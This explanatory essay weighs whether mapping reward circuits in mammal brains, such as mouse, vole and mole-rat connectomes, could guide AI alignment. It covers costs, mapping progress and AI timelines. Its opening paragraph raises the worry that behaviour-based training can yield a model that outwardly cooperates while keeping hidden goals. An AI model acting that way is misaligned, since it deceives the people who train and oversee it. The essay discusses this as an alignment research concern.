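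Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne made a stronger criticism in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (August 2025), arguing that rewarding a model's outward behaviour seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. They compare the result to a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about anyone. Lindsey's observation fits this worry, but it doesn't show that a reward copied from the brain would do better. Unless developers could reliably detect what a model was thinking, they would have to base that reward on outward behaviour too.

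Researchers could compare the two approaches by training one copy of a model on written principles and another on a reward modelled on human approval or sympathy, then testing which behaves better in situations unlike its training. They could base the reward on Byrnes's current theory, without waiting for a map of the brain.

### What has to be mapped

To find the actual reward circuits, Marblestone and Payne want complete connectomes of mammalian brains. The existing maps of mammals cover fragments of cortex, which omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They propose to map five brains and compare them:

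- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
- a tree shrew, which is territorial and more closely related to primates
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies.

The programme would cost $150 million over five years, or $30 million per brain. If it began in January 2027, it would finish a male mouse brain by the end of 2028, label the reward circuits in 2029, add the other species in 2030 and complete the data in 2031.

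Marblestone and Payne have a stake in this plan. Payne runs E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops the mapping technology, and Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio. Their cost estimate is also far below earlier ones. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a projection by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping one mouse brain would take about $10 billion and 15 years.

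Most of that money would pay people to correct errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, puts this proofreading at more than 95% of the cost. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce its own random combination of protein tags, so that software can tell it apart from the neurons around it as it traces its path. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations.

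Eliminating proofreading would cut the cost from $10 billion to about $500 million, still roughly 17 times what Marblestone and Payne budget per brain. Payne also expects imaging to cost a tenth of the usual amount, and analysis a tenth or less. With both savings, the total would be about $50 million. Their budget is therefore conceivable, but only if nearly everything works.

### How much of a mouse brain exists

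The mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. In April 2025, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). The map took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now funds a larger effort. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes a Harvard centre that will image 10 cubic millimetres, and NIH lists the centre's grant as running until August 2028. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* reports the reconstruction of some of the neurons in a much smaller piece.

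| Map | Volume (mm³) | Share of the mouse brain | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 1 | 0.2% | Visual cortex |
| Harvard, in progress | 10 | 2% | Hippocampal formation |
| E11 Bio, some neurons only | 0.01 | 0.002% | Hippocampus |

None of these includes the hypothalamus or brainstem. A complete map of a mouse brain would include both, but it is uncertain when one will be finished. In December 2024, Payne predicted one within five years, helped by a tenfold increase in mapped volume each year. The mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than E11 Bio's piece, so at that rate a complete map would take 4.7 years from October 2025, when E11 Bio released PRISM, and would be finished in the middle of 2030.

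NIH's schedule is slower. Its May 2026 call for proposals, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, describes a ten-year programme, with the first five years for developing the tools. The first grants began in 2023, so most brain-wide mapping would happen between 2028 and 2033. For humans and other primates, the programme requires only maps of how regions connect, which wouldn't show how individual cells in a human reward circuit are wired together.

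Other researchers also disagree about how close a mouse connectome is. In *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain*, a University of Illinois Chicago team says it might finish one in three years once its microscope works properly. But Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach." The largest finished map by number of neurons is a fruit fly's, with 166,000, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons.

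Smaller maps might be useful sooner. Januszewski and Jain report that a complete map of a larval zebrafish is in progress. Zebrafish have a hypothalamus, so this could be the first chance to trace a vertebrate's innate drives from end to end, though probably not the social drives that matter most for AI. Researchers could also map only the hypothalamus and brainstem in several mammals. This would cost much less than mapping whole brains but would miss many of the long connections to the cortex and striatum. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for a complete fly connectome, is planning a service for smaller comparative projects.

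A finished map would also be only a starting point. Researchers have had a detailed map of the fly's main learning centre since 2020 but still can't write down the fly's reward function. Marblestone estimates in Asterisk that testing Byrnes's theory would take several large mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

### Compared with forecasts of AI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, these systems would exist before anyone had mapped one mouse brain. Marblestone told Patel that in an AI 2027 scenario this research is "not super practical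 and relevant."

His own forecast was closer to ten years. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years, though he admits that it could be sooner or later. In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century.

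If the slower forecasters are right, neuroscientists could have several mammalian connectomes by the early 2030s and a decade or more to experiment on the circuits. But the panel answered before many of the year's advances, and several forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. Patel himself now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The schedules for mapping brains also depend on money nobody has yet committed and technology that doesn't yet work at the necessary scale.

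### Could AI speed up the neuroscience?

AI could help most with proofreading. Januszewski and Rieger trained their tracing software partly on artificial neuron shapes and reduced its errors by 4.4%, which they estimate would save 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, proofreading the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years. A hundred proofreaders would need 36 years, or less than two if the software made 95% fewer errors.

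AI can't speed up everything this much. In the cost breakdown that Payne adapted from the Wellcome Trust, imaging one mouse brain by electron microscopy takes five years before much of the proofreading can begin. More or faster microscopes would shorten this, but someone has to build them. Experiments on living animals also take time. Testing how five days of isolation affects a mouse takes at least five days, and testing how an animal's upbringing affects it as an adult takes weeks or months. Researchers can run many such experiments at once, but they need the results of one round to usefully plan the next.

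An AI that could design these experiments and interpret the results would already be very capable, and its objectives would have come from text, graders and written principles. The neuroscience would therefore come in time only for its successors. Developers would also have to trust this AI's account of what objectives those successors should have, so they would need a reasonably safe AI before they could use findings about the brain to build a safer one.
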